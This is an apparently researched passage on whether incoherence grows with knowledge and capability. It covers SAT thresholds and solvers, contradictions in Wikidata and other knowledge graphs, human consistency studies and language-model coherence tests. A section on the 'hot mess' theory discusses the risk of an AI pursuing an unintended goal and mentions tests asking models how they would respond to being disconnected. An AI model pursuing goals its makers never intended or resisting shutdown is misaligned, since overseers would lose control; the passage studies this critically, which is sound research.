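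The cost also depends on how an agent writes its beliefs down. *Local Consistency and SAT-Solvers* (2014) describes a family of problems with treewidth 2*w* − 1, where *w* is a parameter of the family. Translating them into true-or-false propositions, one for each possible value of each variable, raises the treewidth to 2*wv* − 1, where *v* is the number of values per variable. With *w* = 2 and *v* = 10, the treewidth rises from 3 to 39, although the translation adds no information about the world.

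### When random statements stop fitting together

Experiments with random statements show that a growing set can become inconsistent abruptly. Researchers start with *n* propositions and add three-part statements such as "A or B or not C", choosing the three propositions at random and negating each with probability 1/2. When *n* is large, almost all sets with fewer than about 4.27 statements per proposition are consistent, and almost all sets with more are inconsistent.

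A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of where the change happens. Each statement rules out an eighth of all assignments of truth values, so after *m* statements an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ assignments survive. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 statements per proposition. The change comes earlier, because a few rare sets with enormous numbers of surviving assignments keep the average high. With 1,000 propositions and 4,500 statements, the average is still about 10⁴⁰, but nearly every set has no surviving assignments.

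Physicists' methods predict a turning point near 4.267 statements per proposition. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that random sets are almost always inconsistent at a ratio of 4.268. The best lower bound, 3.52, is much further from the prediction. For a long time nobody could rule out that the turning point drifts as *n* grows. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Carenini and then OpenAI proved this year that it settles at a fixed ratio for every statement length.

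OpenAI's proof relies on what Gamarnik calls frozen variables. A proposition is frozen if every assignment that makes all the statements true gives it the same value. A new three-part statement contradicts a consistent set only if all three of its propositions are frozen at values that make it false. If a share *f* of the propositions is frozen, the chance of this is (*f*/2)³. When a tenth are frozen, about 1 new statement in 8,000 causes a contradiction, and when half are frozen, 1 in 64 does. Gamarnik shows that the number of frozen propositions, averaged over the whole process of adding statements, is at most a constant times the cube root of *n*. For most of the process, then, a new statement is very unlikely to cause a contradiction.

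Sets near the turning point are the hardest to check. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) ran a standard program, MiniSat, on random sets with 75 propositions and counted how many times it had to guess a truth value. The median was low when there were few statements, peaked near 4.26 statements per proposition, and then fell again. *The random K-satisfiability problem* describes the same pattern in earlier experiments. When there are few statements, many assignments work and the program soon finds one, while with many statements each guess quickly leads to a contradiction. Near the turning point, the program can make a long series of plausible guesses before reaching a contradiction.

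Sets beyond the peak are still hard, though less so than those at the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the turning point, resolution almost always needs exponentially long proofs to show that a random set is inconsistent. Programs like MiniSat rely on resolution, so their running time on these sets still grows exponentially with *n*.

Researchers have found similar transitions when the statements have probabilities attached. In 2011 Marcelo Finger and Glauber De Bona reported one for PSAT.

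These experiments suggest that learning more about the same things is riskier than learning about new things. An agent that doubles both its propositions and its statements keeps the same ratio of statements to propositions, but adding statements about the same propositions raises that ratio towards the turning point. This applies only if the agent accepts statements without regard to whether they are true. A random three-part statement has a one in eight chance of being false, and an agent that accepts only true statements stays consistent however many it holds.

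### What satisfiability programs can do

SAT solvers, programs that check whether propositional statements are consistent, do far better in practice than the worst-case theorems might suggest. They routinely handle industrial problems with millions of propositions, according to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017). For example, engineers use them to look for faults in computer chips by describing the chip and a possible fault as a set of statements. If the statements are inconsistent, the fault can't occur.

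The most successful method for such problems is conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a truth value, works out what follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies a combination of choices that caused it and adds a statement that rules the combination out. If putting Ann at table 1 and Ben at table 2 leaves Cora with nowhere to sit, the solver records that Ann isn't at table 1 or Ben isn't at table 2. It then avoids that combination as long as it keeps the statement, however it seats the other guests.

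A problem's size is a poor guide to how hard it is for SAT solvers. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) notes that they can solve many very large industrial problems but fail on most random ones, even though those are smaller. They can also fail on small puzzles that researchers design to be difficult, such as the pigeonhole principle.

Nobody has a complete explanation of why the industrial problems are easier. *Recursive Backdoors for SAT* (2021) points out that many of them don't belong to the classes known to have fast tests, such as Horn rules. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reports that they often have high treewidth, so low treewidth can't fully explain why they are easier. Industrial problems do tend to have communities, which are groups of propositions that share many statements with one another and few with the rest,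 and solvers tend to be faster when the communities are more distinct.

Communities can't fully explain why industrial problems are easy either. If we add thousands of small, easy, unrelated groups of statements to a hard problem, it will have very distinct communities and still be hard. According to *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016), different kinds of industrial problem are probably easy for different reasons.

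An annual competition measures solvers' progress. In 2025 the organisers used 400 problems, including 62 that they didn't already know to be consistent or inconsistent. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best ordinary solver solved 327 within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. In the main competition, a solver that answers "inconsistent" must supply a proof, and the answer counts only if another program can check the proof in time.

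For 2026, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the winning parallel solver, gives these results:

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved by the best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The parallel solver could use about six times as much processor time per problem as the main winner, and it solved 24 more problems. The cloud entry could use five times as much as the parallel solver and solved one more than it did. The comparison is rough, because the solvers and time limits differ and only one entry qualified for the cloud track. But it fits the theory that extra computing power helps little with problems whose solving time grows exponentially with size. The totals are lower than in 2025, but the organisers choose different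 problems each year, so the drop doesn't mean that solvers got worse.

The October algorithms won't help with the remaining problems, and refining them probably won't change that. Majdoddin calculates that, for unrestricted three-part statements, no algorithm with the same general design as Anthropic's can beat existing methods when there are fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ propositions.

The competition results don't show what share of an agent's belief sets a solver could check. The organisers look for problems that are challenging for current solvers, and most of the industrial problems describe things that people designed, often in separate modules. An agent's beliefs may be more or less interconnected than the parts of a chip.

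A solver also needs a complete list of statements in propositional form. Nobody has such a list for a person, and writing one would require deciding what the person believes and which beliefs are related. Beliefs that use "all" and "some" may have no finite translation into propositional form. Checking degrees of belief requires a different program, which may have to solve many satisfiability problems for a single set.

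Even with a complete list, a solver gives the same yes-or-no answer for the model's agent with 500 conflicts as for the one with 5 million. Related programs called MaxSAT solvers could tell the two apart because they look for the fewest statements to give up, but that is the NP-hard repair problem.

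## Observations of large knowledge bases and tests of people

Nobody has a complete list of a person's beliefs, but researchers can inspect every statement in a public database, and some databases hold billions of statements. The largest contain millions of conflicts or more, though the number of conflicts per statement varies enormously and doesn't simply rise with the size of the database. Studies of people cover far fewer beliefs and choices. In those studies, people with more education tend to be slightly more consistent, and more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

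### Contradictions in linked data

Many organisations publish facts on the web as triples, such as "Lionel Messi, country of citizenship, Argentina". Computer scientists call a large linked collection of triples a knowledge graph. It usually also contains general rules, for example that every penguin is a bird or that nothing is both a person and an organisation.

In *Analysing Large Inconsistent Knowledge Graphs*, De Groot, Raad and Schlobach searched three large knowledge graphs for contradictions. They counted the groups of triples that produce a contradiction only when every triple in the group is present. A practice file about pizza includes a deliberate example with three rules: anything with a topping is a pizza, all ice cream has a topping, and nothing is both pizza and ice cream. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three conflict if any ice cream exists.

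Existing programs couldn't search billions of triples at once, so the researchers split each graph into overlapping pieces of at most 5,000 triples and searched each inconsistent piece for up to 20 seconds. They chose this size limit after a trial on a smaller collection of 888,017 triples. In that trial, they found no contradictions in pieces of up to 500 triples, two kinds in pieces of up to 1,000, 39 kinds in pieces of up to 5,000, and no additional kinds in larger pieces.

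Checking small pieces of a graph misses so many contradictions because each one involves many triples. In the three large graphs, the most common kinds involve 11 to 14. Typically, an item belongs to two categories, and chains of "every A is a B" statements place these within two broader categories that can't share members.

| Graph | Triples | Contradictions found | Contradictions per 1,000 triples | Kinds of contradiction |
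| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOD-a-lot, a 2015 crawl of linked data | 28.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 39 | 222 |
| DBpedia, from Wikipedia | 1.04 billion | 101,349 | 0.1 | 13 |
| YAGO, from Wikipedia and two other sources | 159 million | 18.1 million | 114 | 135 |

The smallest graph has the highest rate of contradictions per triple. DBpedia is more than six times the size of YAGO, but its rate is over a thousand times lower. Three graphs can't establish a trend, and the rate also depends on the rules, because a graph with few rules about what can't overlap can contain few kinds of contradiction, even if its authors were careless.

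The counts are also rough, because the search can find the same contradiction several times in overlapping pieces and miss others because of the time limit. The search took 158 hours for LOD-a-lot on a server with eight processors. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a survey, describes a faster method by Heiko Paulheim and Heiner Stuckenschmidt, who trained a classifier to predict which sets of facts are inconsistent. The classifier is fast enough for very large graphs, but its answers are approximate.

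### Wikidata's constraints

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that volunteers and automated programs edit. It had about 118 million items in July 2025. Its editors write constraints on how to use each relation, for example that a place of birth must be a location. The software reports violations but doesn't prevent them.

Constraint violations can come from missing information or overly narrow constraints as well as from contradictions. Information is missing, for example, when Wikidata lists Ann as Ben's spouse but not Ben as Ann's. *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) gives an example of a constraint that is too narrow, in which an animal called Max has the film *The Mask* as its "notable work". The entry is correct, but it violates the constraint because the editors left individual animals off the list of who can have a notable work.

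Checking one of these constraints can be slow on a graph this large, even though it requires no exponential search. Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, checked five types of constraint. The median time per relation was between 55 and 175 seconds for each type, and the slowest check took almost an hour and a half. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, wrote queries for all 32 types then in use. When they ran a sample on Wikidata's public query service, they had to skip many of the relations with the most violations because the queries exceeded the service's 60-second limit.

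Shenoy and colleagues found that only about 0.7 percent of statements with a constraint on the type of their subject violated it (3.6 million of 513 million). The violation rate was 0.08 percent for constraints that editors had marked as mandatory and 20 percent for those marked as suggestions. Editors may take more care with mandatory constraints, or they may mark a constraint as mandatory only if the data already fit it.

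Editors seem to remove violations. Of the deleted statements with a mandatory constraint on the subject's type, a third violated it, about 400 times the rate among the statements that remained.

### More repairs and more violations

*Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. Its figures for 13 types of constraint add up to about 21 million violations in 2019 and 193 million in 2023. The total rose ninefold even though editors had resolved about 14 million of the original violations, or two-thirds, by 2023. Almost half of the 2023 total came from one type, which requires a relation to have a single value.

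For nine of the types, the researchers also compare their 2023 figures with those of an earlier study that used data up to 2018. Five of them illustrate the range:

| Constraint | Growth in statements covered | Growth in violations | Violations per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The relation has a single value | 3 times | 280 times | Rose |
| The subject is of the right type | 4 times | 10 times | Rose |
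| The item has another required statement | 1.5 times | 4.5 times | Rose |
| No two items share a value | 3.8 times | 2.8 times | Fell |
| The reverse relation is present | 3 times | 1.4 times | Fell |

Violations per statement rose for six of the nine types and fell for three. Ferranti and colleagues found that most of the new violations came from newly created constraints, so the increases may not show that relative incoherence rises as a store of knowledge grows. For example, editors began to require that entries for official websites, and similar entries for other web pages, include the language of the page. These requirements produced more than 1.8 million violations.

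The rising count therefore partly reflects rising standards. Similarly, an agent that discovers new connections among its old beliefs could find more conflicts even if none of the beliefs had changed.

Editors can also remove violations by relaxing a constraint. They eliminated 375,000 by no longer requiring a particular kind of date for each position a person has held. A repair can also create new conflicts. Wikidata requires cast members to have a suitable occupation. Editors resolved 396,000 violations of this constraint by adding 14 occupations to the permitted list and removing two, but the constraint gained 863,000 new violations over the period.

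There is no consistent series of figures after 2023. Peng and colleagues report about 6 million violations of type constraints in 2026, while Ferranti and colleagues counted 34 million for subjects alone in 2023. The lower figure doesn't establish that Wikidata has improved, because the totals depend heavily on which statements researchers include. Shenoy and colleagues, for instance, left out relations that link to identifiers in other databases.

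Peng and colleagues also produced a cleaned copy of Wikidata with no type violations. Language models checked the links between categories, a program simplified the constraints, and the researchers discarded every fact that still violated the constraints. They lost 7 percent of the original facts, and some of the discarded facts may have been true. Because the models judged each link between categories separately, some chains of links are odd. For example, classifying books as communications media is reasonable, but further links then make a book a kind of state.

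### A few mistakes behind millions of conflicts

*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports that in August 2024, when Wikidata had 113 million items, it contained about 10 million violations in which an item or category belonged to two categories that editors had declared incompatible. A few mistakes can cause a huge number of these violations.

They then looked for the most general categories that caused conflicts. For example, Wikidata placed "bow" under both "gun" and "draft weapon", which are supposed to be incompatible. Correcting "bow" would probably also correct its 26 subcategories. They found 14,480 such root categories, but more than 10,000 came from one mistake, in which editors had used "gene" for both an abstract sequence of information and a physical molecule. All the root categories therefore come from at most 3,728 mistakes.

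The count includes only violations of incompatibilities that editors have written down. Doğan and Patel-Schneider point out that most pairs of categories can't overlap in the real world, but they found only 7,027 pairs declared incompatible in Wikidata, which has millions of categories.

Wikidata has tens of thousands of contributors, who rarely read one another's entries and share no single goal that a contradiction would hinder. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) attributes the accumulation of errors partly to Wikidata not prioritizing corrections over additions. A single agent that acted on its beliefs would have more reason to repair them, so the growth of conflicts in Wikidata is a poor predictor of how conflicts would grow among such an agent's beliefs.

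### A sample of Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used a language model to look for contradictions in the English Wikipedia, because a program can't check ordinary prose against formal constraints. They drew 700 facts at random, and the model searched the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicted each one. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample, were inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia.

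With a sample this small, the 99 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5 percent, or roughly 38 million to 122 million facts. The true rate may be higher because the model may have missed some contradictions. The rate is the share of facts that contradict at least one other, so a fact that contradicts ten others counts once.

More than half of the contradictions in a larger collection the researchers assembled were differences between numbers, and many of those numbers differed by only one. In one case, an article gave 1515 as the year a French nobleman received a new title, while a table elsewhere dated the title to 1492, the year he was born. Anyone who saw both entries could spot the problem, but finding the other entry is difficult, as in the example of Smith and the lit match.

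Eight experienced editors found 65 percent more inconsistencies in the same time with the model than with their usual tools. The model was less reliable without human help, and rated an inconsistent fact from the test set as more suspicious than a consistent one only about 75 percent of the time.

### Cyc's separate contexts

The designers of Cyc chose not to keep their whole knowledge base consistent. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give computers common sense, and his team wrote the assertions by hand in a logical language. As the knowledge base grew, they divided it into contexts called microtheories, which R. V. Guha analysed in his 1991 thesis, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications*.

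Each assertion in Cyc belongs to a context. One context can contain the assertion that there are no vampires, while another, about the novel *Dracula*, contains the assertion that Dracula is one. A context can also inherit assertions from more general ones, so the *Dracula* context doesn't need its own copy of the fact that people have two legs. When Cyc answers a question in a context, it uses only that context's own and inherited assertions. These are supposed to be consistent with one another, but they can contradict assertions in unrelated contexts.

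This greatly reduces checking, as the compartments do in Cherniak's account of memory. Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 contexts with 1,000 assertions each, and every context inherits another 1,000 from a common core. Checking every pair in the whole collection would take about 500 billion comparisons. Checking only the pairs that can appear together in a context would take about 1.5 billion, or 0.3 percent as many.

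Some of the assertions that contexts separate only appear to conflict. "There are no vampires" is compatible with "in the novel, Dracula is a vampire", and the context supplies the words "in the novel". Other assertions do conflict, such as rival theories of the same disease, and keeping them in separate contexts prevents problems only until a question requires both. Someone also has to decide which context each assertion belongs in, and a new assertion in the core has to be consistent with every context that inherits it.

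Even within a single context, no algorithm can determine in every case whether Cyc's statements are consistent, because its language can express "all" and "some". The designers reduced the amount of checking and accepted that some contradictions would be found only during use.

### Twenty-five choices by Dutch adults

Measuring people's preferences is easier than listing their beliefs, because an experimenter can decide which choices to offer. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 choices online to each of 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

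In each round, the person divided a budget between two accounts, and the computer randomly set how many points the budget would buy in each. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, each with equal probability, and the person received 25 cents for every point in that account. A person who put the whole budget in one account therefore risked receiving nothing if that round was picked, while one who put the same number of points in both would receive the same payment from either account.

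Suppose a budget buys up to 100 points in the blue account or 50 in the red, and someone chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the prices are swapped, and the same person chooses 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, the other round's choice would have cost 80 percent of the budget, so the two choices together violate GARP, the test for cycles in purchase records.

The researchers scored consistency with an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. The index is the largest fraction by which all the budgets can be multiplied without leaving any violations, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The person in the example scores 0.8, since at 80 percent of each budget the other choice is no longer strictly cheaper. The score depends only on the most serious conflict, so one bad cycle lowers it as much as several equally bad ones.

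The average score was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 over 50 choices, even though more choices give more opportunities for conflict. Choi and colleagues found the following differences within the Dutch sample:

| Group with the lower average score | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
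| --- | --- | --- |
| Older people | Younger people | 5.1 |
| People with low incomes | People with high incomes | 3.3 |
| People with less education | People with more education | 2.6 |
| Women | Men | 2.4 |

The score also predicted wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Controlling for income in earlier years barely changed the result. This correlation suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

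However, people can score high without choosing sensibly. Someone who always put everything in the blue account would score 1, even though the red account sometimes offered many more points for the same money. Each account was equally likely to pay, so a sensible person should have treated them alike. To test for this, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped. With these added, the average score fell to 0.733.

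Everyone made twenty-five similar choices about two accounts. The experiment therefore measures local coherence, and can show whether some people avoid conflicts better than others when the number of possible conflicts is fixed. It can't show what happens when better-educated people also have more beliefs and goals to reconcile, or how many conflicts there are in everything a person believes and wants.

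### Coherence and accuracy in forecasters

In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Guanchun Wang, Sanjeev Kulkarni and colleagues studied probability judgements from about 16,000 people. Before the 2008 American presidential election, each person answered 28 questions about who would win particular states. Some questions were about combinations, such as the chance that a candidate would win both Ohio and Florida, so a person's answers could conflict like the commuter's figures for rain and a late train.

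The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from the closest coherent set. People whose answers were more coherent tended to be more accurate, and giving their answers more weight produced better group forecasts than a simple average. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked additional related questions to detect incoherence. Adjusting and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30 percent over a simple average.

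Part of this relationship is mathematically necessary, because moving incoherent probabilities to the closest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever happens, as the commuter's figures illustrated. But the gain can be tiny, so incoherence is probably also a sign that someone has guessed or answered carelessly.

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since someone who treated every state as an independent coin toss would be perfectly coherent. These studies also compare people on small sets of related questions, so they don't test whether a forecaster who follows a thousand subjects has more conflicts in total than one who follows ten.

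### Political knowledge and connected opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse asked how closely people's political opinions fit together. He gave the example that wanting the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its budget balance is logically inconsistent, although any two of these opinions are compatible.

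Converse found that candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 had more closely connected opinions than a sample of the public. He measured how well a person's opinion on one issue predicted their opinion on another, using a scale on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For pairs of domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. For pairs with one domestic and one foreign issue, it was 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public.

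But connected opinions can still be inconsistent. Suppose half of a population wants more spending, less revenue and a better budget balance, and the other half wants the reverse of all three. Each opinion then predicts the other two perfectly, yet each person's three opinions conflict. People can also adopt a party's positions as a package without considering whether they are consistent.

The gap may also be partly due to measurement error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that a single survey question is a noisy measure of what someone thinks. When they averaged the answers to many questions on the same subject, ordinary voters' opinions looked much more stable and more closely connected.

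If politically informed people see more connections among issues, their opinions can also conflict in more ways. A correlation across many people can't show whether they resolve those conflicts, so researchers would have to compare each person's opinions with one another.

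## Language models and expert judgement: does incoherence rise with capability?

Researchers can question a language model far more thoroughly than they can question a person, because they can ask it thousands of questions, each in a fresh session where it can't see its earlier answers. They can also put the same questions to weaker and stronger models. In most tests of this kind, stronger models contradict themselves less. The best-known evidence that capability makes agents less coherent comes from a survey of researchers and a study of how models' errors vary, neither of which counted contradictions.

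### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This proposal, known as the hot mess theory, challenges the common worry that a highly intelligent AI would relentlessly pursue a single goal its makers never intended. Sohl-Dickstein argued that acting on only one goal is a very strong constraint. The constraint should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent, because more intelligent systems are more complex and complex systems are harder to control.

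People seem to fit the theory, since they are apparently the most intelligent animals but pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they rarely seemed to be pursuing some other goal, and small changes in wording could change what they did. But the argument considers only that a more complex agent has more constraints to satisfy, and such an agent may also be better at satisfying them. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that sufficiently intelligent agents might use their intelligence to become more coherent.

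Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four listed 60 entities, a mix of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, reports these results again.

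The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for incoherence. A crow does many more puzzling things than a sea anemone, but its actions don't necessarily conflict.

The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well one could explain the entity as pursuing a single fixed utility function, how well its behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected in February 2026 that these are different properties. The first two descriptions suggest an agent that wants something simple and specific, which is why a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google. The third concerns parts of an agent that work against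 each other, as when someone repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment without changing their approach.

This objection seriously weakens the survey as evidence about coherence. An agent's preferences are coherent if a single ranking fits them, however complicated that ranking is. Someone with twenty unrelated hobbies may have perfectly coherent preferences and still not appear to pursue one goal. The survey may therefore show only that people think more intelligent agents want more complicated things.

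### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele and colleagues looked for a measure that didn't depend on opinion. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

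*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) approximates error incoherence on multiple-choice questions as the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If a model answers a question nine times, choosing the same wrong option eight times and the correct one once, its error incoherence is 1/8, or 0.125.

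Hägele and colleagues tested three leading models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), each in several sizes. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

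The clearest result was that error incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote out longer reasoning before answering. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. On GPQA and SWE-bench, attempts with reasoning longer than the median for that question had much higher error incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

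But longer reasoning may not cause the incoherence. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason longer on an attempt because it has already gone wrong. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed about the same.

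The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, error incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though the trend on that group was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Larger models had less bias and less variance overall. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

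In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so error incoherence rose. The researchers suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

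### How the ratio can rise while answers become more consistent

Error incoherence is measured as a fraction of total error, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 questions and makes 100 scattered mistakes on the others. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time to only 5 questions and makes 50 scattered mistakes on the others. The large model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but scattered mistakes are 50 of its 100 total, compared with 100 of 600 for the small model.

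| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers it always repeats | 500 | 50 |
| Scattered wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Total wrong answers | 600 | 100 |
| Error incoherence | about 17% | about 50% |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one, but its error incoherence is three times as high because it avoids most of the mistakes the small model repeats.

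Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original study's own data. They measured how spread out a model's answers were, how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families.

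This is compatible with the finding that variance makes up a growing share of the error in some settings, but it shows that the finding is poor evidence that larger models are less consistent. The four measures also don't prove that a larger model's beliefs fit together better, because a model that has learned the answer to a question will keep giving it.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the paper's experiments. It also criticises the paper's measure of incoherence, because a model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if most of that error was variance, while a program that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the small models in one experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, which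 is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

A commenter added that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. An expert at rock-paper-scissors should choose unpredictably, and this measure would treat that variation as incoherence.

Another commenter defended the link to AI risk. They argued that a highly capable agent with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it, so it should fail in the same way each time. Varied errors are therefore some evidence that a model is not such an agent. But the commenter thought the study was extremely weak evidence about AI much more capable than today's.

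One co-author agreed with some of the criticism and wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the study measured. The co-author added that the team hadn't studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and in their blog summary Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. The revised abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, which is correct only if "incoherent" refers to error-incoherence.

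### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Tests published in the autumn of 2026 come closer to coherence as philosophers define it, because they compare a model's answers to different questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability. In one example, a newspaper reports that a textile plant won't close, and the newspaper may be careful or careless. Given its record and the other evidence, there is a 25.8 percent chance that it is careful. The chance of closure is 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

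0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these figures in separate sessions, then compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The table shows the average gap in log-odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50 percent. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes while reasoning.

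| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

Opus and the smaller, faster Haiku are the only two models from the same developer, and Haiku's average gap was about three times that of Opus. The models differed most when more judgements had to fit together. On simpler questions that supplied every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On claims with several connected parts, Haiku's gap was 0.38 even when the question supplied every probability, and 0.80 when it used only words such as "usually". GPT-6.1 Sol's corresponding gaps were 0.01 and 0.16.

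Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made answers less coherent. When rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were on average neither more nor less coherent. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' result, because they measured whether repeated answers to one question agree, while Potash measured whether answers to different questions fit together.

Potash also used the different wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting conflicts. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Averaging would not help with Gemini's, which tended to persist across wordings.

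Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a model. They gave 15 models a stock's recent returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40 and 38.33 percent, but gave the combined range 81.67 percent. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked by buying tickets on the two ranges and selling one on the combined range.

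The average guaranteed profit per dollar was about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model and 20 cents for the least. The models differed much less in accuracy, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). But coherence did not simply follow general capability. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of much newer and stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.

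Further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B suggest that connections between questions make coherence harder. Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit used to measure incoherence, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were connected. The profit was higher for the more closely connected sets, by about 0.1 cents per dollar for questions about two stocks and about 0.2 cents for questions about two days.

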